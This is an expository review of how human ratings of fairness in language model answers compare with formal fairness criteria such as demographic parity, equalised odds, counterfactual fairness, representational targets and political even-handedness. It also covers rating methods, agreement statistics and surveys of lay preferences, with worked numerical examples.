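# How people judge the fairness of language model answers, and how those judgements compare with normative fairness criteria

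## Fairness criteria and ways of measuring fairness judgements

People who read a language model's answers often have a view on whether they are fair, biased or politically slanted. Researchers and companies collect these views from survey respondents, paid annotators or ordinary users, and use them to compare models and to tune them (train them further so that they answer differently). These ratings record perceived fairness. A normative criterion is a stated standard that an output must meet to count as fair, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many such criteria, some of them as formulas, and a person's rating of an answer can differ from the result a formula gives.

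Most of the fairness formulas come from work on classifiers, algorithms that sort people into categories such as accepted and rejected, or likely and unlikely to repay a loan. A language model can also do this, for example when it screens CVs, but it mostly writes prose, and some of the formulas can't be applied to prose because there is no classification to measure.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A different token early on can change the rest of the answer, so the same question may get a different reply a minute later. Companies also put a hidden set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and changing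 it changes the answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that each run of its test generates new responses and that results may vary by somewhat more than the reported margins of error. A rater typically sees one answer, while a claim about the model covers the whole range of answers it could have given.

### Criteria for decisions about people

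The classifier criteria need only three symbols. A is the group a person belongs to, Y is whether that person is actually qualified (1) or not (0), and Ŷ is whether the model accepts (1) or rejects (0) them. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model accepts.

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Y appears nowhere in this formula, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, build their two objections on that. A lender could pick carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, so long as the percentages match. This can happen without any ill will where data on one group are thin. The criterion also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' base rates differ, a base rate being how common the trait is within a group. Their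 replacement, equalised odds, compares like with like:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, and that unqualified people also have the same chance in both groups. Equal opportunity is weaker because it applies this requirement only to qualified people.

Accuracy parity requires the same share of decisions to be correct in each group, P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = b). *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) describes this as giving all subgroups "equally reliable predictions". The groups may still differ in which errors they suffer. Predictive parity requires that, among the people the model accepts, the same share be qualified in each group, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b). Calibration applies the same idea to scores, so a score of 0.7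 means a 70% chance of being qualified in every group.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in A and 30 in B. One model accepts all the qualified applicants and no one else. Another must accept 40% of each group and makes as few errors as it can, so it rejects 10 qualified people in A and accepts 10 unqualified people in B.

| | Accept exactly the qualified (A / B) | Accept 40% of each group (A / B) |
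|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 50% / 30% | 40% / 40% |
| Qualified people accepted | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% |
| Unqualified people accepted | 0% / 0% | 0% / 14% |
| Correct decisions | 100% / 100% | 90% / 90% |
| Qualified among the accepted | 100% / 100% | 100% / 75% |

The perfect model satisfies equalised odds, accuracy parity and predictive parity, but fails demographic parity. It also fails the "80% rule" of the legal literature, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a one-sided variant of demographic parity. That rule requires the lower acceptance rate to be at least four fifths of the higher, and 30% is only three fifths of 50%. The 40% rule passes demographic parity and also accuracy parity, since it makes ten mistakes in each group. It fails equalised odds, which compares wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately, because the mistakes in A are all wrongful rejections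 and those in B are all wrongful acceptances. Any common rate between 30% and 50% produces twenty errors in total, but the rate determines how they are divided between the groups.

None of these criteria guarantees a sensible decision. A lottery that accepts 40% of people at random satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds on average, but gets about half its decisions wrong. Predictive parity (for rejections as well as acceptances) and equal opportunity also cannot in general both hold when base rates differ between groups and the predictor makes mistakes, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues discuss in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

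### Criteria for similar people and for the same person

Group statistics leave the single applicant out of view. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started instead from the principle that similar people should get similar treatment, which is individual fairness:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the probability of each outcome the system gives person x (for example, 70% accept and 30% reject), d measures how different two people are for the task, and D measures how differently the system treats them. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of acceptance can differ by at most ten percentage points. If d is zero between any two qualified people, the 40% rule above fails this condition, because it rejects some qualified people in A and accepts every qualified person in B.

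The criterion depends on the similarity metric d. Dwork and colleagues wanted d to be public and open to revision, perhaps set by a regulator or proposed by a civil rights organisation, and they considered finding such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

Counterfactual fairness, in the strict sense of Kusner and colleagues, compares a person with the same person in another group:

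P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

X stands for the person's observed features. Checking the equation requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how some variables cause others. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background traits from the features, then sets the group to a′, recalculates everything that depends on group, and checks whether the prediction changes.

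Their example is a car insurer that sets prices by car colour alone. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars more than others do, but they drive no more aggressively. The insurer never looks at race, but changing a driver's race would change the colour of their car and therefore the price. So leaving the group out of the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, does not ensure counterfactual fairness.

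The counts for the 200 applicants do not show why only 30 people in group B are qualified, and the result of the strict test depends on the reason. If belonging to B held people back, for instance through worse schools, even the perfect model fails the test, because it relies on a consequence of group membership.

Nobody has a causal model of the people who write to a chatbot. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that the causal structure is often hard to identify even for a single task, and a general-purpose model is used for countless tasks. Researchers who test language models therefore use a looser requirement, that the answer should not get worse when only the user's or the subject's group changes. They change only a name or a stated identity in the prompt and compare the replies. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*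 (2026) requires similar task-relevant behaviour across the two prompts, not identical text.

Two replies will differ by chance even without a change of group. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) accounts for this by drawing a list of replies for each group and requiring that the expected difference between the lists, on a chosen measure T, stay below a tolerance ε. The evaluator chooses T and ε, and a loose tolerance will let almost any difference pass. Anthis and colleagues object more fundamentally to swapping words, because a person who had grown up in another group would differ in far more than what shows in a prompt.

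The words "for the worse" matter too, because the same answer for everyone is sometimes the wrong answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the case of a synagogue hiring an executive director. American law lets it restrict the search to Reform Jews, so a model that tells the synagogue to ignore religion has the law wrong. By their count, 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models rested on treating groups alike. They also separate three kinds of test:

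- Descriptive tests have a factual answer, as with the synagogue.
- Normative tests rest on a value that someone can dispute, for instance that people who differ only in age, gender or race should have equal chances of a loan.
- Correlation tests, such as comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", leave open whether the text ought to mirror the world as it is or as it should be.

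### Criteria for who appears in a text

When a user asks a model to invent a chief executive in the United States, there is no applicant or true outcome, and the prompt specifies no group. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) examined thirteen formal criteria, including all those above, and found that none determines what share of the invented executives should be women. They argue that no single character can be an error, because an invented person has no true gender. Only the mix over many answers can be fair or unfair, so judging it requires a representational criterion, a standard for how often groups appear and how they are portrayed.

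Zheng and colleagues list several possible targets for the share of women among American chief executives. The target is 50.0% if every category should get an equal share, 49.8% if the text should match the resident population, and 33.0% if it should match the people who now hold the job. The six models they tested produced between 77% and 100% women, which is above all three targets. A corrective target would deliberately depart from current figures to offset past exclusion. Zheng and colleagues insist that a corrective rule counts as a criterion only if its author says which groups gain, by how much, on what grounds and who loses. They also accept that there may be no numerical target that applies.

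Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, who worked with generated images and not text, offer a simple measure of distance from whatever target the user declares. Take the observed share p of each group, subtract the target share q, square the result and add up over the groups:

Alignment error = Σ (p − q)²

The example in the table is a list of ten notable people in a field where 20% of workers are women. The corrective target of 35% is arbitrary.

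| Target | Women in ten | Error with 2 women | Error with 3 women | Error with 5 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal categories, or resident population | 5 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0 |
| People now in the field | 2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Corrective, set at 35% | 3 or 4 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.045 |

The list with two women fully meets one standard and falls far short of another, and a reader cannot tell from the list which standard applies. If a model filled each place independently, with a 20% probability of naming a woman, about one list in nine would contain no women and only three in ten would contain exactly two. A single all-male list is therefore weak evidence about the model. Unlike invented characters, real people can be checked for whether they did notable work in the field. The share of women among those who did may also differ from the 20% in the field as a whole.

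The equal-category and resident-population targets share a row only because the trait is gender. With ten religions, equal shares would give 10% to a religion that has 2% of the residents. The equal-category target also depends on how the evaluator draws the categories. Splitting one group in two raises its members' combined share, even though the population is the same. In tests by Zheng and colleagues on race, religion and sexual orientation, replacing the population target with equal categories changed the typical score by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the same model answers.

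They prefer the resident population as the target. They accept the current workforce only where someone has a reason to reproduce it, as in a labour market simulation, because its make-up partly reflects barriers to entry and discrimination. Their argument is about invented characters and applies less strongly to a list of real people, where the user is partly asking for the record of the field. Anthis and colleagues treat the right gender mix for search results on "CEO" as an open question.

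Counting how many people from each group appear does not measure the "in what light" half of the criterion. A list of five women and five men would meet the equal-category target even if the model described the men by their discoveries and the women by their marriages.

### Political even-handedness

For political questions, the groups being compared are viewpoints. Anthropic tests for even-handedness with paired prompts that request the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as a case for the Democratic healthcare policy and a case for the Republican one. A language model, acting as judge, reads both replies and gives a low score if, for example, one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points. The judge also notes whether each reply acknowledges opposing arguments and whether the model being tested refused. Anthropic's test covered 1,350 pairs on 150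 topics.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) follows the same rubric and measures the gap in refusals and hedging by subtracting the score for the reply on the "pro" side from the score for the reply on the "con" side. A positive gap means that the model refused or hedged more when the user argued against the proposal. This measure has the same structure as the loose counterfactual test, but it varies the user's politics instead of their race or gender.

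A pair test suits requests that have an equivalent from the opposing side, but many political questions have none. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a separate standard for each type of prompt, including purely factual questions, requests to argue a position, questions with a false premise or loaded term, and questions about what ought to happen. Senior experts wrote the rules, modeling them on editorial norms in journalism and government. Under these standards, a one-sided essay can be neutral if the user asked for one but a failure if the user asked an open question.

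Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by the reaction of readers. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. Discard every answer that could be replaced by one that pleases one side more and the other side no less. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it where the two sides' approval is closest:

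y* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

In an invented example, two political sides score three possible answers. The first answer scores 0.80 and 0.45, the second 0.65 and 0.63, and the third, which might be a refusal, 0.30 and 0.30. The third is perfectly balanced, but it is eliminated because both sides prefer the second. The second is then chosen because its gap of 0.02 is smaller than the first answer's gap of 0.35. A test for slant alone, meaning a systematic lean towards one political side, would have accepted the refusal.

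Unlike the other definitions, neutrality as balanced approval is calculated from people's opinions, so it can't be met regardless of what they think. Equalised odds, by contrast, can hold even when everyone thinks the decision is unfair. Balanced approval can still differ from one person's judgement, because a partisan may give the highest rating to an answer that fails the criterion.

### How researchers measure judgements

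The simplest instrument is a rating scale. Stray and colleagues showed people an answer and asked how much they agreed with statements such as "This AI response is fair", on a five-step scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". They converted the steps to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaged them. An average of 0.5 can therefore mean that everyone chose the midpoint or that half the raters strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. The conversion also treats all steps as equally large, although raters need not see them that way.

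Raters also differ in how they use scales, with some staying near the middle and others often choosing the extremes. Paired comparison avoids this problem by asking which of two answers is fairer. Developers often collect preferences this way to train a reward model, which predicts ratings, and then use its scores to tune another model. The drawback is that the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so a thousand texts make almost half a million pairs.

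Best-worst scaling reduces raters' work. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) had raters pick the most and the least gender-biased sentence from sets of four machine-written sentences. If a rater shown sentences A, B, C and D picks D as the most biased and A as the least, those two choices order five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B and C unordered. Each of the 1,000 sentences appeared in eight different sets and so collected 16 to 24 judgements. A sentence's score is the share of its judgements that were "most biased" minus the share that were "least biased", rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For example, a sentence with 20 judgements, nine of them "most" and one "least", gets (9 − 1) / 20 = 0.4, or 0.7 after rescaling.

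Comparisons rank texts from least to most biased, but they don't show whether any of them is fair. Every rater might find even the least biased of four sentences unfair. To learn whether people consider an answer acceptable, researchers need a rating scale or a yes-or-no question.

All these methods let the rater decide what "fair" means. Organisational psychologists, who study how employees see their employers' decisions, distinguish four kinds of fairness. Distributive justice concerns the outcome, procedural justice the process used to reach it, informational justice the honesty and thoroughness of the explanation, and interpersonal justice the respect and courtesy shown to the employee. For example, an employee can resent a pay decision and still think the procedure was sound.

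Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*, adapted such a scale to chatbots. Respondents rate their agreement with ten statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover, among other things, whether outputs are unbiased, accurate, just, polite and mindful of many people's concerns, and whether explanations are honest. The researchers dropped items that made no sense for a chatbot, such as whether the procedure gives people a voice. In responses from 123 American users, the items fell into two clusters rather than four, one for politeness and one for everything else. The sample is small, but the result suggests caution about reading four kinds of justice into what people say about a chatbot. The items also concern chatbots in general, so respondents may not have a particular chatbot answer in mind.

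### Correlation and agreement

Studies of fairness judgements report two kinds of number that are easy to confuse. The first is a correlation, written r, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one set falls in exact proportion as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise and fall in exact proportion). It does not depend on how high or low the scores are overall. If one judge gives four models 95, 90, 80 and 60 points and another gives them 75, 70, 60 and 40, the correlation is 1, even though the second judge scored every model 20 points lower.

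The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two raters reach the same verdict. When Anthropic checked its model judge against OpenAI's GPT-5, the two agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs. Their overall scores for the models correlated at r = 0.86, though this figure is rough because the test covered only six models. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The model judges' higher agreement does not show that they were more correct, because judges that share a bias can agree on the same wrong verdicts.

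Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when one verdict is common. If two people each call 90% of answers fair at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 85% observed agreement, kappa here is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor. If each rater called only half the answers fair, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% observed agreement would give a respectable kappa of 0.70. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can handle many raters, scales with several steps and missing ratings.

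Neither statistic suits best-worst scaling. When raters disagree about which of two almost equally biased sentences is more biased, their disagreement is useful because it brings the two scores closer together. Hada and colleagues therefore used split-half reliability. They randomly split the judgements on each set of four sentences into two halves, computed a ranking from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation over 100 random splits was 0.86, so a second round with the same raters would probably produce much the same order. All 20 raters worked at Microsoft Research India and had some knowledge of the subject, so this result can't be used to predict how other people would rank the same sentences.

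## Why judgements and criteria can be expected to differ

Raters usually judge a single answer, while most fairness criteria require comparing how often a model does something across many answers. The criteria also conflict with one another, and meeting one of them can require giving a false answer. Some disagreement would therefore remain even if every rater were careful.

### One answer and many answers

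Suppose a model is curt to 60% of the women who ask it for advice and to 50% of the men. A woman who gets a curt reply learns very little about this gap. Suppose she thinks it equally probable that the model is curt to women 60% of the time or 50% of the time, the same rate as for men. A curt reply is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times as likely if the rate is 60%, so it should raise her probability for that rate from 50% to about 55%. A courteous reply would have lowered it to 44%. If the rate is in fact 60%, she would typically need about 150 replies for the odds in its favour to reach 20 to 1. She would also have to know how often men get curt replies, which users can't see.

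A researcher who knows neither rate has to estimate both. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 60% and 50%, n is 385. Halving the gap to five points raises it to about 1,560, but a gap as wide as 70% against 30% would show up in roughly 21 answers per group. The argument from single answers is therefore strong for modest disparities and much weaker for gross ones.

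Comparing ratings of single answers by group can still reveal a modest gap, though the ratings will understate it. If raters give curt answers an average fairness score of 0.4 and courteous ones 0.7, the women's answers will average 0.52 and the men's 0.55. The researcher finds this difference of 0.03 even though no rater has judged the disparity itself.

Some single answers contain enough evidence to judge their fairness. A reader can recognise an insult or a false claim about a religion without comparing answers, and a list of ten scientists is already a small sample. A single choice between two people is harder to judge. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a think-tank report, describes an experiment in which language models chose between a man's and a woman's résumé with matched qualifications. The models picked the woman more often across a range of professions,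 but any one pick was defensible because the candidates were equally good. The gap was not apparent when the models assessed the résumés one at a time.

### Criteria that do not carry over to open-ended text

Because the group criteria conflict when base rates differ, a rating that agrees with one of them will often disagree with another. Anthis and colleagues argue that general-purpose language models cannot meet even one demanding criterion, and that better measurement would not change this. They first set aside most existing tests, which measure associations, such as more negative sentences about one religion than another. A model could pass every such test and still not be fair under any of the formal frameworks.

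Their argument begins with fairness through unawareness. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but text has no such column. In their example, a story says that Alice grew up in Portugal, so she found a trip to South America easy. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the grammar, and replacing it with "a country" removes the clue that she visited Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Less obvious signs of who wrote a text are even harder to remove, and language models can guess a person's age, location and gender from Reddit profiles.

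The people who supply information also have a claim to fair treatment. If a user asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, a fair system might give comparable shops similar exposure. If the user asks how coffee beans are roasted, the model can answer from what websites have published without sending anyone to them, which leaves no exposure to share. A rater who receives a clear explanation has little reason to think about those websites, so ratings are unlikely to reflect this kind of unfairness.

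The argument is mainly about how varied the uses of language models are. A fairness guarantee normally applies to a particular population, such as the defendants in one court district, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations it might be used on. Uses also differ in whether gender should be considered. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know it, and someone drafting an email about a dispute at work may want the model to understand how gender matters there. Removing information about gender everywhere would leave a model that is little use for anything. Combinations of traits add to the work, since five traits with four values each make 1,024 groups, and collecting 385 answers from each would mean collecting about 394,000 for a single task.

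Fairness guarantees for individual models also may not hold for the combined system when one model feeds another. For example, two screening models could each satisfy demographic parity by accepting half of group A and half of group B, with a job going only to applicants who pass both. If the two models happen to accept the same people in group A, 50% of that group get through. If their choices are unrelated in group B, only 25% do, so the combined system violates demographic parity.

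The four parts of this case differ in strength. The results on populations and on combined models are based on earlier formal work, while the rest concerns practical difficulties, which can shrink. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, that someone may devise a framework suited to general-purpose models, and that they have not measured how far a model could partly satisfy the existing frameworks. If their argument is right, no one can certify that a model is fair in general, but researchers could still find that it is unfair at a particular task.

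They propose testing models in specific settings for the harms that could occur there, with the people affected helping to design the tests. Developers would have to share how people really use their products. Because nobody could write and score these tests by hand for every use, they suggest that language models could help, but warn that a model used to enforce fairness might reinforce its own blind spots. *HALF* (2025) is one attempt at tests tied to deployment. Its 12 datasets cover realistic uses, and it weights results 3:2:1 by the severity of the possible harm, with news summaries and general chatbots in the mildest class. That weighting is a value judgement, so no formula can refute a rater who rejects it because they believe slanted news summaries can swing elections.

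### When accuracy and fairness pull apart

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis for users who had not asked for them. In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) responded with a test that separates questions of fact from guesses about individuals. They collected 19 American statistics, including income, crime and life expectancy. Their objective questions ask which gender or race has the highest or lowest figure. Their subjective questions describe a scene, such as a security guard deciding which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting, and give each person's name, age, gender and race. The model cannot infer anything certain about any of the four from the statistic, so by their definition a fair model should pick at random. In the published version, *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, they argue that earlier tests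 often confuse factual correctness with fairness.

They score accuracy as the share a of answers that name the correct group. They score diversity by entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over the k possible groups, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even and 0 means always the same group. For a given accuracy, the spread is widest when the other groups share the remaining answers equally, each getting (1 − a)/(k − 1). This gives an upper limit:

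Maximum diversity = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

| Accuracy | Maximum diversity, two groups | Maximum diversity, four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

This limit applies only within one set of questions. A model that can tell a question of fact from a guess about a stranger can do well on both, and the tested models partly did. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right group in 96% of the objective questions on gender, but only 55% of those on race. On the subjective questions, all six models scored above 97 out of 100 for fairness. They did less well when the prompt first stated which groups had the highest and lowest figures. GPT-4o then picked the race that matched the statistic 47% of the time, compared with 30% without that statement and 25% expected by chance.

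The fairness score has odd consequences that ordinary readers would probably object to. A model that accuses a random person of shoplifting gets a perfect score, but many people would say that the only fair reply is to refuse to guess. The score also combines diversity with a second measure, which compares the answers to the "highest" and "lowest" versions of a question. A model that replies "male" to both versions has no diversity, but still gets a perfect score because it treats the two versions alike.

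Questions about real people raise a different problem, because the correct answers may be lopsided. Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 who had won particular Nobel Prizes and acting Oscars and who had founded particular companies. They ran each question five times at each of three randomness settings. Because Nobel winners are mostly men, they compared how often the models recalled women and men correctly, invented a name or declined to answer, rather than asking for an even split of names. GPT-3.5 showed gender gaps. GPT-4 did better, but some gaps remained, notably in the questions it declined.

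A typical reader would miss most of this. Someone who asks for the 1963 physics laureates and gets only Eugene Wigner and Hans Jensen has no reason to suspect that Maria Goeppert Mayer is missing. The same reader might object to an accurate all-male list for another year. Rhue and colleagues distinguish a model that mirrors the real proportions in a field from one that exaggerates them, such as by naming 90% men where the true share is 60%. A reader can't tell the two apart without knowing the true share.

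Opinion questions have no such record to check answers against. In *One world, one opinion?* (2025), Goethals and Rhue asked models in ten languages for the most prominent figures in various fields and found that a few names dominated across languages. Each of those names may be a reasonable choice, so a reader can see how narrow the range is only by comparing answers, not from a single one.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

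A person who sees two groups treated differently may call it unfair, and so do most of the tests that researchers use for language models. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for cases where this is a mistake. It has eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set the correct answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. The first of their two measures, DiffAware, is the share of the "differently" questions that a model gets right. The second, CtxtAware, penalises a model for drawing distinctions where it shouldn't:

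CtxtAware = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions)

A model that correctly distinguishes between groups in 800 of the 1,000 questions that call for it, and also distinguishes in 300 questions that don't, scores 0.80 on DiffAware and 800/1,100 = 0.73 on CtxtAware. A model that always treats groups alike scores 0 on DiffAware but answers half of all the questions correctly.

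Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on two established fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually worsened DiffAware scores, even on questions of fact. Given such a prompt, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions had the opposite effect and led models to draw unwarranted ones. Telling a model to be unbiased without defining "unbiased" leaves the meaning open, as does asking raters about fairness without defining "fair".

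Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They asked ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether group membership mattered in a question before answering it. This gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. On questions about affirmative action, Luna's score rose from 77% to 90%. Asking it instead to reconsider its first answer cut the score to an average of 25% across versions of the request, most of which included an instruction to remove bias.

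Despite this gain, Luna's overall accuracy on the same questions fell from 60% to 52%, which implies that it got only about 14% of the "treat alike" questions right, down from 44%. In the first step, it had judged that group membership mattered in 97% of the questions, when it mattered in only half. When Luna was given the correct first step, its overall accuracy rose to 86%. On two of the other question sets, however, supplying the right or the wrong first step made little difference to most models' answers, so the two-step account explains only part of their behaviour.

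Experiments are needed to test whether people also use equal treatment as a shortcut when they rate answers. Even if they do, disagreeing with this benchmark is not necessarily an error. Four of its eight sets are normative, and one of these is based on the view that employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Because users may hold other values, Wang and colleagues advise them to choose the sets that fit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

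### What it would mean for judgements to match a criterion

When a study finds that ratings "agree" with a criterion, "agree" may mean several things. An invented example with four models shows how these meanings differ. The criterion requires the rates of curt answers to women and men to differ by no more than ten points, and raters call a model acceptable if its average fairness score is above 0.5.

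| Model | Gap in curt answers | Meets the criterion | Average fairness rating | Acceptable to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | Yes | 0.72 | Yes |
| B | 6 points | Yes | 0.68 | Yes |
| C | 12 points | No | 0.63 | Yes |
| D | 20 points | No | 0.58 | Yes |

The raters and the criterion rank the models identically but use different thresholds, since the raters accept two models that the criterion rejects. Conversely, two standards may reject the same models and still disagree about which of the rest is best.

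The table also can't show whether the raters were responding to the gap. The models with wider gaps may also write worse prose, and the raters may have noticed only that. To find out, a researcher would have to change the gap while holding everything else fixed, tell people about the change, and see whether their ratings move. This matching reaction is the hardest kind of agreement to demonstrate. It matters most for tuning, because a developer who trains a model on ratings that follow prose quality will get better prose and may leave the gap where it was. A matching ranking is enough for someone who is only choosing among these four models, and a matching threshold matters to someone deciding whether any of them is fit for release.

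### Whether people or criteria should give way

One view is that a mismatch between judgements and criteria is evidence against the judgements. Most raters have seen too few answers to detect a disparity, and their ratings can't change historical facts, such as who won a prize. An average can also hide the people a criterion is meant to protect. If nine raters in ten belong to a group that a model serves well and score it 0.8, while the tenth belongs to a group it serves badly and scores it 0.2, the average is still 0.74. Anthis and colleagues add that the ratings used to train a reward model come from particular people at a particular time, and that values change.

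The opposing view starts from the role that people's judgements played in choosing the criteria. The careless lender described by Hardt and colleagues counts against demographic parity only because readers judge such lending to be unfair. The random accusation of shoplifting counts against the Fact-or-Fair score for the same reason. The philosopher John Rawls called the general method reflective equilibrium: people adjust both their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. One can also argue that the people who live with a system deserve a say in its rules, much as voters do, even when their judgement is poor.

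Both arguments are sound within limits, but they apply to different judgements. Reflective equilibrium gives weight to considered judgements, which people reach with the relevant information and some thought. A quick rating of one answer is seldom a considered judgement. The argument for giving people a say is strongest on open questions of value, such as what share of the executives a model invents should be women, and it has little bearing on questions of fact.

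To find out why ratings and a criterion disagree, researchers can check what removes the disagreement. If raters change their scores once they learn of a disparity across thousands of answers, their first scores reflected missing information, and the mismatch is no reason to reject the criterion. If informed raters still reject the criterion's result after hearing the reasons for it, and they include members of the group it should protect, the criterion is probably wrong for that use. Informed people may well stay divided on affirmative action. In that case neither the average rating nor a benchmark's answer key can settle the question, and a developer who adopts either is taking a side in the dispute.

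## Surveys and games in which people choose between fairness rules

A person who reads one answer can't see how the model treats other people. Researchers can provide that comparison by describing several fairness rules, or by showing the outcomes each would produce, and asking which is fairest. Most of these studies are about classifiers, images or the division of goods, so they are only indirect evidence about written answers, but they do show which rules people favour when they can see the figures.

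### Early surveys about classifiers

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the formula that best captures what lay people mean by fairness. Demographic parity, the simplest formula they considered, was the best match in both of their scenarios, which involved predictions of criminal risk and skin cancer risk. It remained the best match when they explained the alternatives to participants and made them easier to evaluate. However, according to the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), people gave more weight to accuracy and less to inequality when the stakes were high.

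*How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared three definitions of fairness in two online experiments about loans. Here people tended to prefer a different rule, "calibrated fairness", which divides the money according to the applicants' quality. (This is not the calibration of scores described earlier.) People also showed some support for affirmative action when they knew the applicants' race.

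Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked 502 online workers about bail-decision models that had to sacrifice one kind of equality to get another. A slim majority preferred equal false positive rates for white and Black defendants to equal accuracy or equal outcomes, and a substantial minority preferred the reverse. Participants also disagreed about whether a model was preferable to a human judge.

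These results don't strictly contradict one another. The three teams offered different choices in different settings, so no one can tell which of these differences led people to favour different rules. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises a more basic objection to the work of Srivastava and colleagues. They presented it as purely descriptive, but using lay opinion to pick a formula assumes that people are good judges of what is fair.

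A later experiment suggests that people's choice of fairness rule depends a good deal on which rules they are offered. In *Utility on the Brain*, Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) had 109 science and engineering students in Zurich act as an employment agency that gives job seekers places in a coaching programme. The students saw how often an algorithm's predictions were right and wrong for Black and white job seekers. They chose which of four figures the agency should compare between the groups. Three were accuracy, the acceptance rate (demographic parity) and the share of suitable people accepted (equal opportunity). The fourth, devised for the study, was the share of all job seekers who got a place and then found work.

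Half the students chose a fairness rule directly. The other half reached a rule by answering two questions, first who benefits from a place and then whether the comparison should cover everyone or only the people whom coaching would get into work. The last column shows what random answers to the two questions would have produced.

| Figure to compare | Chosen without guidance (54 students) | Chosen with guidance (55 students) | Expected from random guided answers |
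|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Acceptance rate | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| Equal opportunity | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| Placed and then employed | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Kandul and colleagues conclude that the guidance changed people's preferences, and the two groups did choose differently. But three of the six routes through the guided questions end at equal opportunity, and the guided choices were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. The difference could therefore come from the students' reasoning or from the structure of the questionnaire.

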